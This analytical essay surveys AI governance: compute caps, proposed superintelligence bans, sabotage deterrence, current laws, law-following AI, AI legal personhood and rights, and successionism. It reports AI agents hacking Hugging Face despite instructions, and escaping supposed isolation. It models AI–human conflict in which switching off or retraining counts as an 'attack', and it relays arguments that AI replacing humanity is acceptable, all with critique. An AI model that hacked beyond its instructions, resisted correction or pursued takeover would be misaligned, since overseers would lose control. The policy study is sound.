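The history of arms control supports the case for inspections. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspection system, and then secretly ran an enormous germ weapons programme. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency have tracked uranium more successfully, although some countries have deceived them too. Aguirre wants a similar agency for AI. The United States would first ask its own companies to stop training runs above the cap, and could lift this pause if other countries refused to follow.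 A treaty would come later, and its members would restrict chip exports to countries that stayed out.

### How quickly would a cap lose force?

A fixed cap on computing gets weaker as researchers learn to do more with each operation. If efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, a system that now needs *k* times the cap will fit under it after

ln *k* ÷ ln *g* years

Aguirre cites a study which found that the computing needed for a given performance at image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, a system that needs ten times the cap today would become legal in two and a half years. The other rows of the table use Cunningham and colleagues' lowest and typical figures for AI, and the ninefold yearly gain that would result if the typical pace doubled.

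| Yearly efficiency gain | Years until a system that needs 10 times the cap fits | Years until a system that needs 100 times the cap fits |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 5.7 | 11.4 |
| 2.5 times | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| 3 times | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 9 times | 1.0 | 2.1 |

The cap might slow this erosion, because many efficiency gains come from experiments that also need a lot of computing. An agency could also lower the cap, but it would have to cut it by 60% a year to keep up with efficiency gains of 2.5 times a year. After five years the limit would be about 10²⁵ operations, the level at which Aguirre now asks only for a report.

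Small projects would then become a bigger problem. Aguirre mentions evidence that hardware of a given performance gets about 30% cheaper each year. If both trends continued, a training run that costs 1 billion dollars today would cost about 1.7 million dollars in five years. Many companies and some criminal groups could afford that.

Developers could also spread training across many sites. In 2024 Prime Intellect trained a model using computers on three continents. The training took about 6 × 10²² operations, which is well below even MIRI's cap, and the biggest models still need very fast connections between chips. If they stopped needing those connections, inspectors couldn't rely on looking for huge buildings.

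MIRI's draft would also restrict research into more efficient methods, which would otherwise erode the computing cap. This addresses the cause of the problem but would be intrusive, because a researcher can have a useful idea without using any chips. The United States has kept nuclear weapons designs secret for decades, but AI researchers have already published most of their basic methods. A computing cap is therefore better suited to delaying strong AGI by a few years than to preventing it for ever, and its value depends on what people do with those years.

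### Bans, a single project and an AI nanny

A law can ban AI systems based on what they can do instead of how much computing they use. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent American ban on superintelligence. Their bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set safety rules. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026), a company that broke the law could be forced to dissolve, a "corporate death penalty", and a person could face up to 20 years in prison.

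The bill sets a condition for ending the pause but none for ending the ban. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains, or could easily be modified to do so. The definition also includes any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The word "match" makes it much wider than the usual definition. It would cover strong AGI and might cover the best models of 2026, depending on how a court interpreted "a broad range". The new agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, so a company could find that it had to destroy a product it was already selling.

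TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* notes that regulators would have to decide when improvements across many abilities became unacceptable. A computing cap avoids this dispute because operations are easy to count. But computing is only a rough guide to danger, whereas the bill addresses the danger directly. A law could use a computing threshold to determine which models regulators must examine and a test of abilities to determine which they must forbid.

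*A Narrow Path*, a plan that Aguirre also endorses, would put all of the most advanced AI development under a single international institution. Companies would no longer race each other, and governments could slow the project together. Aguirre thinks this plan would take even more political will than his own. The United States proposed something similar for atomic energy in 1946. Under the Baruch Plan, it offered to give up its bombs once international control was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the plan failed. An AI project would face the same dispute if the leading country had to share its models before it trusted the inspectors.

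Ben Goertzel, who also helped devise the "capped intelligence" scenario, goes furthest. In a 2012 paper he considered building an "AI nanny", an AGI somewhat cleverer than people, with worldwide surveillance and an army of robots. It would stop anyone from developing more dangerous technology, avoid improving itself rapidly, and hand over power to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. It would also do nothing that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it beforehand.

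An AGI nanny could catch secret projects that human inspectors missed. But its designers would first have to build a powerful AGI with the right goals and make sure those goals lasted, which is the problem the nanny is supposed to give people time to solve. A mistake would also be very hard to correct, because the nanny could defeat any opposition.

### Could threats of sabotage replace a treaty?

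Governments that can't agree on limits might impose them on each other. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that any major power would sabotage a rival's AI project before it could give the rival overwhelming superiority. They call this situation "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A country might begin with spying and hidden cyberattacks on training runs, then move to open cyberattacks and finally to missile strikes on data centres. If everyone expected this, no country would gain by rushing to build superintelligence. The paper recommends building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

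This approach has the advantage of requiring little trust, but each side must know how close the other is. Even with access to Anthropic's internal data, METR could estimate only roughly how much faster the company's AI was improving. A foreign spy agency would probably know less, and it might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one, especially if the decisive advance were an algorithm that needed no new construction. Nuclear deterrence is simpler because the attack that triggers retaliation is much easier to recognise.

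Sabotage might also cause a shorter delay than its supporters hope. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed roughly 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them and continued to enrich uranium. A damaged AI project could likewise move underground or spread its chips across more sites.

*What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of Aguirre's essay *Keep The Future Human*, treats sabotage as a likely first step towards war. It argues that the attacks would end only when the parties could no longer race or could no longer attack, and that nuclear-armed states would regard the stakes as existential. Hendrycks and his co-authors would reply that the threat of sabotage works because states fear this war. Both could be right, since a threat can prevent most crises and make the remaining ones much worse. Deterrence seems more useful for persuading states to accept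 inspections than for replacing inspections.

### What does the law require now?

The European Union's AI Act is the strongest law in force. It requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand information, test a model, order a company to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

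Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, object that the Act does not directly address the risk of human extinction. The Act's preamble mentions problems of control and models that copy themselves, though, so regulators have some basis for raising the subject. Aguirre makes the more serious criticism that the Act can keep a dangerous system off the European market but can't stop a company from developing one elsewhere. The Act also exempts military AI.

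California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and normally have 15 days to report critical safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and sets a 72-hour reporting deadline. Both laws mainly require disclosure, and a developer can train a model without asking either state for permission.

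| Rule | Operations used in training | What the rule requires |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | over 10²⁴ | Prohibition |
| EU AI Act | over 10²⁵ | Assessment and reduction of serious risks |
| Aguirre's proposal | over 10²⁵ | Reporting |
| California's act | over 10²⁶ | Published safety plans and incident reports, for large companies |
| Aguirre's proposal | over 10²⁷ | Prohibition |

MIRI's proposal, one of the strictest, would therefore prohibit some models that are too small for the EU to presume a systemic risk under present law.

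The United States has no comparable federal law. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that in June President Donald Trump set up a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release. In September he signed an accord with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. AP says the accord includes internal and external auditors to assess safety. It is also voluntary, so a company that ignored it might suffer bad publicity but would not break the law.

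Druzin and colleagues argue that states already have a legal duty to do more about AI risk. They rely on the right to life in human rights law and on the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty does not justify delay when the possible harm is serious and irreversible. Their argument could help campaigners and courts, but lawyers still dispute the principle's exact legal meaning. Even a clear duty wouldn't settle whether a government should choose audits, a cap or a ban, and no international court could easily force a great power to comply.

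### Will Congress act?

The Sanders and Casar bill had little chance of passing when they announced it. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) noted that the Republican Congress had struggled to agree even on weaker rules, although several employees of leading AI companies supported the ban. The Democrats then won the November elections. After Wang's warning later that month, Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause and a ban and said Congress couldn't wait until 2027, according to Common Dreams. Sanders plans to bring the bill back in January, when the new Congress meets.

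A bill may need more than a majority in Congress to become law, because the president can veto it and overriding him takes two-thirds of both chambers. Trump told the United Nations in September that his government would encourage superintelligence and not "rein it in", as reported in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. This suggests that he would resist a pause, but not that he wants machines far cleverer than people, because he was using "super intelligence" as his new name for AI in general.

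Local voters may slow the industry before Congress does. UA.News' *US Senator Sanders calls AI an emergency*, citing a TechCrunch report, says that Americans voted on 47 local measures about AI data centres this year and approved only one that supported building them. Such votes can delay construction, but they are weak evidence that voters want a ban on superintelligence, since people may oppose a data centre because of noise or electricity prices.

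Some companies now want laws as well. On 30 November Dario Amodei published a sequel to *We Must Pace the Frontier*, his September essay arguing for slowing AI progress enough for safety work to keep up. Under his proposals, described in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, companies would assess a model's risks before training it, and the government could block models that failed independent safety tests. Evaluators inside each company would have access similar to an employee's.

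Amodei also suggests a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to develop its successor. With a 90-day wait, a company could do this at most about four times a year, however quickly its AI worked. The wait would give evaluators time to test each model, and METR needed 11 weeks for its review of Anthropic. But the rule would not limit how much each model improves on the last, so a company might make bigger improvements each time. Casar replied that blog posts were nice but laws were better, and repeated his call for a ban.

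### Have companies slowed down on their own?

In March 2023, industry leaders and others called for a six-month pause in an open letter, but no pause followed. Companies did more in 2026, after their own systems caused trouble. In August, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until the end of the month. In September, it announced a wider pause on training and testing its most capable models with tools, then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic has delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

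These decisions show that a leading company can stop. But the pauses were short, and each company chose when to start again. By late November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2. A six-week delay could be enough to repair a known fault, but it is much shorter than the years a treaty might take.

Amodei still rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He cites the benefits of AI, his belief that companies can build it safely, and the danger that authoritarian states would build it first. He says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed safe AI was possible. Anthropic would be judging its own work, with a great deal of money at stake.

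### What have the United States and China agreed?

In September the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on AI (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Both governments also promised a direct channel for reporting AI incidents, in official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The channel might have been useful during the Hugging Face breach if the agents had attacked a Chinese company, since China could have mistaken an accident for an American operation.

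Before the November meeting in Shenzhen, the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After the meeting he announced that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. The agreement limits delegation to AI, though an officer who approved every recommendation within seconds might satisfy it, and it does not restrict how powerful the AI may be.

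Neither the US nor the Chinese government has accepted a cap. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control, while Trump opposed global regulation. Xi's position leaves more room for a treaty, but a country that is behind has an interest in slowing the leader. Inspections would test how sincere either government was.

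### Would controls concentrate power?

Large companies can afford lawyers and auditors more easily than small ones, so licences may protect the firms they are supposed to restrain. Controls on chips are more worrying, because a government that can switch off dangerous AI could also switch off its opponents' computers. Aguirre concedes that his plan looks a lot like nationalising computing power, but argues that this would be safer than a government taking over the most powerful AI itself.

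He also suggests dividing the authority among several regulators, whose signatures a chip would need to keep running. If it needed signatures from any three of five regulators, no single government could approve a forbidden project or shut down a lawful one, though three acting together could still abuse the system.

The objection applies much less to caps than to a single project. Many companies could compete below a cap, and Aguirre would exempt models well below it from strict liability. A single project would have no competitor to expose its mistakes or offer an alternative, and whoever controlled it might control everyone else. Having no rules could also concentrate power, if one company or country won the race. So the objection is a good reason to choose limits that leave many developers in business, rather than to reject limits altogether.

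### Would the least careful developer gain?

If careful developers slow down, a careless one may overtake them. This is the usual argument against an American pause, with China as the careless rival. Whether a country gains by breaking an agreement depends on whether it could control the AGI it built.

In an invented example, two countries each get a value of 5 if both hold back and use safer AI tools. A country that builds superintelligence alone gets 10 if it keeps control, and its rival gets −5. If control fails, both get −100. At a 2% risk of failure, cheating has an expected value of 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 100 = 7.8, which is more than 5, so a selfish government would break the agreement. At a 10% risk, the expected value falls to 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, and the same government would keep it.

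That government would still need to know that its rival was keeping the treaty too. If the rival raced ahead at a 10% risk, holding back would be worth 0.9 × (−5) − 0.1 × 100 = −14.5. If joining the race gave each country an even chance of winning but raised the risk to 12%, joining would be worth 0.88 × 2.5 − 0.12 × 100 = −9.8, which is still bad but better than holding back. Two governments that both fear losing control could therefore race anyway because neither can check on the other. Inspections would help them but would do little to stop a government that thought the risk was only 2%.

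Export controls can also reduce what a careful country loses by waiting. On 16 November the United States tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes Bessent saying that China is probably "many years behind" in building its own chips. He used the American lead as a reason to keep going, but a lead of several years would also allow a pause of several months. There would be less time for a pause if China could smuggle in chips, copy American models, or use more efficient algorithms to do more with the chips it has.

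## Could the law govern AI systems themselves?

Treaties and licences apply to the people who build and use AI. They would do little about a strong AGI that its developers could no longer stop, or about one that broke the law on a government's orders. Some legal scholars therefore want the law to give the machines themselves duties, rights or both.

### Why ordinary law fits badly

Legislators write laws for people. Even a company, which the law treats as a person, acts through human beings whom a court can punish. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) points out that AI agents, much like animals, can act but cannot violate the law. After the Hugging Face breach, a prosecutor could have investigated OpenAI or its staff, but could not have charged the agents.

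Punishment might not deter AI systems. Salib and Goldstein (2026) note in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that an AI system is its owner's property, and that a company will normally switch off or retrain a system whose goals differ from the company's. A system that expects this has nothing more to lose by breaking the law. The threat of being switched off may deter agents like those in the July breach even less, since several of them volunteered to end their runs early.

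A court also needs a way to enforce its decisions. It can freeze a company's bank account, and the police can arrest the directors. Chesterman (2026) warns in *From Slaves to Synths?* that a superintelligence might predict and block any attempt to restrain it, or manipulate the officials responsible.

Many crimes also require intent, which is hard to establish in a machine. Other laws permit acts that are harmless when only a few people do them, such as a trader cancelling an order, but a million AI agents cancelling orders in the same second might crash a market. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) raises both problems and suggests that legislators may have to amend the law. They would have to start early. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) calls it naive to assume that the legal order will adapt by itself.

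### Machines that refuse illegal orders

O'Keefe and colleagues want developers to build law-following AI, which would serve its user loyally but refuse to do anything illegal. They would require it in high-stakes settings such as government, and it would have to follow a broad set of laws, including the core of constitutional and criminal law. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) traces the idea to the law on agents and employees. Someone who commits a crime on an employer's orders is still responsible for it, which makes it harder for employers to profit from crimes by delegating them.

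The proposal would matter most where machines replace soldiers and officials. "AI henchmen", O'Keefe and colleagues' term for agents that obey any order, would not have mutinied as the tsar's troops did in 1917. Legal immunity often protects officials from lawsuits afterwards, so it is important that somebody refuses to carry out illegal orders. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that before giving AI agents any state power, governments should check that the agents will obey the law even when told not to.

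Today's models can read statutes and court judgments in ordinary language. Earlier writers imagined that programmers would translate a few legal rules into computer code, which is nearly impossible for a phrase such as "reasonable force". O'Keefe and colleagues expect future agents to find the relevant law, reason about it, keep track of changes and consult lawyers in hard cases. If a police force told such an agent to track a suspect's phone, the agent would check whether this required a warrant and refuse if the police didn't have the one they needed. If courts disagreed about whether that kind of data required a warrant, the agent would ask a lawyer first.

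The agent would have to ask quite often. If 100 of every 100,000 orders were illegal and the agent misjudged 1% of each kind, it would object to 99 illegal orders and 999 legal ones, so about nine in ten objections would be mistakes. Lawyers could review all 1,098 and release the legal ones, but as in the off-switch game, this would take time, and impatient users would prefer an agent that objected less.

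The lawyers might also work for the person who gave the order. In 2002 lawyers at the US Justice Department advised that physical pain counted as torture only if it was as intense as the pain of serious injury, such as organ failure. The department withdrew the advice two years later, but an agent that deferred to these lawyers could have helped with torture in the meantime. An independent judge would be a safer adviser but would probably take longer to respond.

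A machine that always followed the law would follow unjust laws too. The US Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 required officials to return people who had escaped from slavery, and let the officials order bystanders to help. Many people defied the act. Ranking the constitution above ordinary statutes would not have solved this problem, because the US Constitution then also called for the return of escaped slaves.

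O'Keefe and colleagues ask only that machines refuse illegal actions, so designers could also let them decline some legal ones, as many doctors decline to take part in executions. But someone would have to choose which ones. O'Keefe and colleagues consider the law a more legitimate guide for AI than a set of values. That view is reasonable in a democracy, where voters can replace the people who write the laws but not those who choose a company's values.

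The argument fails if the owners of the machines also control the legislature. In March 1933 the German parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament, including laws that departed from the constitution. The Act received the necessary two-thirds majority, but only after the authorities had excluded the Communist deputies, many of whom were under arrest. A machine that followed the statutes currently in force would have enforced the cabinet's decrees. To refuse, it would have had to decide that the Act was invalid, although Germany's courts accepted it.

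Designers could tell machines to ignore any change to certain basic rights, but this would also block legitimate reforms. A compromise might be for machines to ignore any law that gave their owner new powers until after another free election. The owner could still retrain the machines to drop the rule, and a corrigible machine would allow this. Someone independent of the owner would therefore have to keep inspecting the machines.

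Developers also can't yet make machines reliably follow the law. O'Keefe and colleagues say that leading companies already instruct their agents to do so, but the hacking incidents of July 2026 suggest that agents can fail to follow such an instruction when a task is hard to finish.

### Could an AI be a legal person, as a company is?

A company can own property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name, a status lawyers call legal personality. Chesterman notes that temples in India and a river in New Zealand have it too, and sees little doubt that a state could extend it to AI. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider treating the most advanced robots as "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause.

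If robots were legal persons, their victims could sue them, but could collect only what the robots owned. A delivery company could register each of its robots as a person and give it 10,000 dollars. If one of them injured a pedestrian and a court awarded her 2 million dollars, she would receive only 10,000, and the company could deny that it owed the rest. Chesterman calls this kind of liability "an empty formality" if the machine owns nothing, and fears that people would use AI persons to avoid blame.

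Judges can already make a company's owners pay if they have used the company for fraud or injustice, which is known as "piercing the corporate veil". Judges could do the same to the owners of an AI system, but a pedestrian hurt by a robot would first have to prove the abuse, while the engineers insisted that the robot had acted unpredictably.

Compulsory insurance would help an injured person more than giving robots legal personality would. If one robot in 10,000 caused a 2-million-dollar injury each year, a yearly premium of about 200 dollars a robot would cover the damages, even if no robot were a legal person. Chesterman favours such financial guarantees, along with traceable code and strict duties of oversight. Machines don't need legal personality to do business either. Under the US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, software can already conclude valid contracts on behalf of the people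 who use it.

Another weakness of the comparison with companies is that companies consist of people. A fine costs the shareholders money, so they have a reason to replace the managers. An AI might have nobody behind it with a similar reason to change its behaviour. An AI can also copy itself. If one that owed a million dollars made a thousand copies and one copy disappeared with the money, a judge would have to decide whether the other 999 still owed the debt.

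Legal personality would be most useful for an AI without an owner, such as one that had escaped and was earning money online. Its victims could then claim its assets, if a court could find and freeze them. Chesterman concludes that most legal systems could make AI a person, but that none has to and none should for now. Of the intermediate options he lists, the most practical is probably to let machines act for people in limited fields, such as logistics, but never in their own name, so that a person or company is always liable.

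### Rights as a route to peace

Salib and Goldstein would give AGIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, mainly to keep people safe. They have in mind machines of roughly human ability whose goals differ somewhat from people's. Such a machine could do enormous damage but could not be sure of winning a war.

They model the conflict as a game in which each side can attack or hold back. People attack by switching the AI off, retraining it or taking total control of it. The AI attacks by doing anything that would permanently stop people from pursuing their own goals. The payoffs in this version are invented. The first number in each cell is what people get and the second is what the AI gets.

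| Without trade | AI holds back | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| People hold back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| People attack | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the AI holds back, people get 4 by attacking and 3 by holding back. If the AI attacks, people get 1 by attacking and 0 by holding back. Attacking is therefore better for people in both cases, and the same is true for the AI. Both sides attack and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leads to a worse result for both.

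A peace agreement would not solve the problem, because no court would be left to punish a side that broke it and won. A right not to be switched off would also fail with these payoffs. If people granted this right but kept the AI working for them, the two sides might split the payoff of 4 that people would otherwise get from a successful attack. The AI would need more than 1 to prefer this to fighting, and people would need more than 3 to prefer it to leaving the AI alone, which adds up to more than 4. Salib and Goldstein show that such a right could work with other payoffs, but people would still be tempted to withdraw it when it became a burden.

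Contracts are more promising because both sides gain from them. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time. A court can enforce a deal of this size, and the two sides can trade again afterwards, whereas an attack ends trade for good. If future trade is worth 5 to each side, the payoffs become:

| With trade | AI holds back | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| People hold back | 8, 8 | 0, 4 |
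| People attack | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Peace is now stable, because a side that attacked a peaceful partner would get 4 instead of 8. But war is stable too, since a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this and call the new game a stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag if they all cooperate, but each will chase a hare instead if he doubts the others.

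The trust that peace requires depends on the value of trade. Let *t* be that value and *p* the probability that the other side holds back. Holding back is worth (3 + *t*) × *p*, and attacking is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*), so holding back is better when

*p* > 1 ÷ *t*

If trade is worth 5, each side needs to believe there is more than a 20% chance that the other will hold back. If trade is worth 2, each side needs to believe the chance is more than 50%. If trade is worth 1 or less, no amount of trust is enough.

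Salib and Goldstein think granting the rights would itself build trust by signalling that people intended to cooperate. They also cite evidence that trade reduces conflict between people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded with each other have less religious violence today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. However, the European powers traded heavily with each other before going to war in 1914.

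Trade would also have to last long enough to be worth more than an attack. In Salib and Goldstein's example, a successful attack is worth 5,000 and each exchange is worth 3, so trade is worth more after 1,667 exchanges. They leave out any discount for the future and say that including one would generally just mean more exchanges. This is too optimistic, because if each exchange carried more than a 0.06% chance of being the last, the expected total value of trade would never reach 5,000.

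Progress in AI could end trade between people and AI. If people expected the AI to become unbeatable in a few years, they would have a reason to attack while they could still win, and the AI would have a reason to strike first. Salib and Goldstein therefore oppose giving AI a right to improve itself, to copy itself freely or to keep its abilities private. These limits would be hard to maintain if companies were already using AI to build better AI.

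### Would people have anything to sell?

The extra 5 depends on people having something the AI wants. At first they would own nearly all the computers, land and power stations, but they could sell each of these only once. After that they could offer only their work.

Salib and Goldstein hope that comparative advantage would keep human work valuable even if the AI were better at everything. They imagine an AI that cares only about finding prime numbers. If it is short of chips, it may hire people to look after its servers rather than use chips to steer repair robots. But people need energy, and Salib and Goldstein concede that an AI short of energy would do better to seize the power supply and let people starve.

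Even if people kept some work, their work might be worth too little to prevent a war. In Restrepo's model, nobody earns more than it would cost to replace them with computing. If trading with people were worth only 0.5 to the AI, holding back would give it 3.5, which is less than the 4 it could get by attacking.

The destruction caused by war could still protect people. Salib and Goldstein consider a war that would destroy 20% of all resources and that either side had an even chance of winning. Each side would expect to end up with 40%, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gave each of them more than that. This protection shrinks as the AI gets stronger. If the AI had a 99% chance of winning a war that destroyed only 5% of resources, it would expect to get 94% by fighting, and people could keep only about 6% in a peaceful deal.

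### Who would enforce the contracts?

The AI would have to trust human courts to rule against humans. Salib and Goldstein point out that foreign companies' property is secure in many countries even though the companies can't vote, because governments that taxed them too heavily would lose the benefits of trade. But governments sometimes accept that loss. Salib and Goldstein mention the Portuguese Inquisition, which took the property of wealthy merchants of Jewish descent and damaged Portugal's commerce. The United States also took the Black Hills from the Sioux despite having a treaty with them.

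Courts would also need power over the AI. They could seize any money it kept in an ordinary bank. But Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would make no difference if the AI were strong enough to ignore the courts.

Treating humanity as one player is also a simplification. A company benefits when it replaces an AI that has the wrong goals, but everyone shares the risk that the AI will fight back. One company could therefore start a conflict that most people would have given something up to avoid.

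The greatest drawback of the proposal is that it treats switching off and retraining as attacks, although developers now use both to correct their mistakes. Salib and Goldstein reply that rights would change little for systems weak enough to control, and would mostly help with stronger ones. But people may not notice when a system becomes too strong to control. OpenAI, for example, believed it had isolated the agents that attacked Hugging Face. A government that granted rights too early would make dangerous systems harder to correct, while one that waited too long might face an AI that had already decided to fight. Salib and Goldstein suggest that an AI should lose its rights if it uses its wealth to become more dangerous, but inspectors would have to be able to detect such use.

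### What if nobody knows whether the machine has interests?

Salib and Goldstein's argument works even if AI feels nothing, just as companies can hold rights without feelings. Other people want to give AI rights for the AI's own sake. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood*, expects engineers to build machines that might be as conscious as humans or might experience nothing. He doubts scientists will agree on a theory of consciousness in time to tell which.

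If such machines are conscious and people deny them full rights, people may enslave and kill them by the million. Granting full rights to machines that feel nothing would sacrifice human interests to things that have no interests. Schwitzgebel imagines a fire in which rescuers can save either six robots or five people. If the robots have equal rights, the rescuers should save them and let the people die. With equal rights, deleting a dangerous AI could also be murder, and testing one by deceiving it about its surroundings could be wrong.

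Schwitzgebel argues that even a small chance that a machine is conscious matters, so it is not enough to go by what is more likely. Suppose a machine has a 15% chance of being a person in the moral sense and costs 10 dollars a month to run. Deleting it to pay for a film subscription would be like exposing a human being to a 15% risk of death for the same reason.

One compromise would be to give each machine 15% of a person's rights. Rescuers at a fire who had to choose between five people and a group of robots would then save the people unless there were at least 34 robots. But if the robots were conscious, this would make them second-class citizens, and if they were not, people would still be left to die whenever enough robots needed saving. Votes would be even harder to divide, because software is easy to copy. In a country with 10 million human voters, 100 million AI systems with 15% of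 a vote each could win every election.

Salib and Goldstein avoid the question of consciousness by basing rights on observable behaviour. This approach makes sense for contracts, but it doesn't settle whom the rescuers should save.

Schwitzgebel's own solution is to avoid building machines whose moral status is unclear. Developers would make only systems that are clearly not persons, or systems that clearly are persons and that people would treat as equals. He admits that this could rule out some of the most advanced AI projects for as long as scientists disagree about consciousness. It would also need nearly all major companies and governments to cooperate, which he thinks is unlikely.

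## Would replacement by better minds be acceptable?

Schwitzgebel worries that giving machines equal rights could cost human lives. Successionists go much further and think it would be acceptable, or even good, for suitable AI to replace humanity altogether. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The material of a mind does not matter morally, so a mind in silicon could count as much as one in a brain.
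2. Machine minds could have more of whatever makes lives valuable.
3. Preferring human beings just because they are human is a prejudice.
4. Replacement by such machines could therefore be acceptable or good.

These premises are not enough to support the conclusion. The family next door may be kinder and happier than our own, but that is no reason to give them our house. A successionist also has to explain why people and machines can't both have a future, and why the gain from replacing people would justify the loss.

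The philosopher Derek Shiller argues in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) that people have a strong moral reason to give future generations a much better world if doing so requires comparatively little sacrifice. He concludes that if engineers could design artificial creatures with better lives than ours, people should arrange their own extinction, because those creatures would make better use of the planet's resources. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Earth can support either 10 billion people whose lives are worth 50 each or 10 billion machines whose lives are worth 80 each. Each person who takes a machine's place then lowers the total value by 30. Shiller's condition about sacrifice rules out a massacre, so the obvious way to meet it would be for people to stop having children.

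His reasoning is strongest if people and machines must share a crowded planet. But machines need no air or farmland, and the Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. Machines that could operate in space could therefore leave the Earth to people and give up almost nothing.

### Who wants a successor?

The roboticist Hans Moravec called intelligent machines "mind children" in a 1988 book of that name. Jan Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025) quotes him as saying that he was less alarmed than many because he saw the machines as "ourselves in more potent form". Moravec expected them to support people through a comfortable retirement, after which people would fade away. His model is inheritance, in which parents die and their children carry on.

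Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, also compares AI to children, whom parents guide and teach but do not control like machines. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes his view that AI may "displace us from existence" and that people should not resist the succession. But parents can let go because children start life with human feelings. A toddler already wants affection and company, and upbringing builds on that. Parents also take the risk of letting go with their own child, whereas a company that released an uncontrolled superintelligence would impose that risk on every family on Earth.

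Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, is more selective. He wants a "worthy successor", a mind so capable and so morally valuable that people would gladly let it determine the future of life. He sets two main conditions. The successor must be conscious, so an unconscious machine that filled the galaxy with factories would not qualify. It must also keep developing new abilities and new kinds of value, which he calls "autopoiesis", and this rules out a blissful machine that never changed. Someone could accept these conditions and still oppose every current AI project. Faggella has argued for international governance of AGI, and an interview with him for the NonZero Newsletter (2026) covers kinds of succession to avoid.

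The physicist Guillaume Verdon founded effective accelerationism, or "e/acc", in 2022. His case rests partly on thermodynamics. He argues that the universe tends towards futures in which matter captures more free energy, and that people should help this process along. The physics is debatable, but even if it is right, the existence of a physical tendency does not show that people should further it. Verdon has written that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", which is weaker than wanting people to disappear.

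Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes a symposium that Faggella held in New York in September 2025. Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, as did people from think tanks that shape American AI policy. One researcher from a major AI company said it would be all right if humans didn't survive, because AI had learned from human writing and the human spirit would live on in it. Vox concludes that successionism is no longer a fringe view. The guest list shows that it has reached influential companies, but people who accept an invitation to such an event are a poor sample of those companies' staff. Some of the guests also hoped to transform humanity rather than end it.

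In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026), a philosopher and critic of all these movements, argues that the focus on successionism hides a larger group. Torres thinks many people in Silicon Valley reject replacement by separate machines only because they hope to merge with machines and become the successors themselves, and calls both groups "pro-extinctionist". The label is a stretch for Amodei, who has written that uploaded minds might someday help humanity overcome its physical limits. Torres admits that Amodei would probably never say publicly that the biological species should die out.

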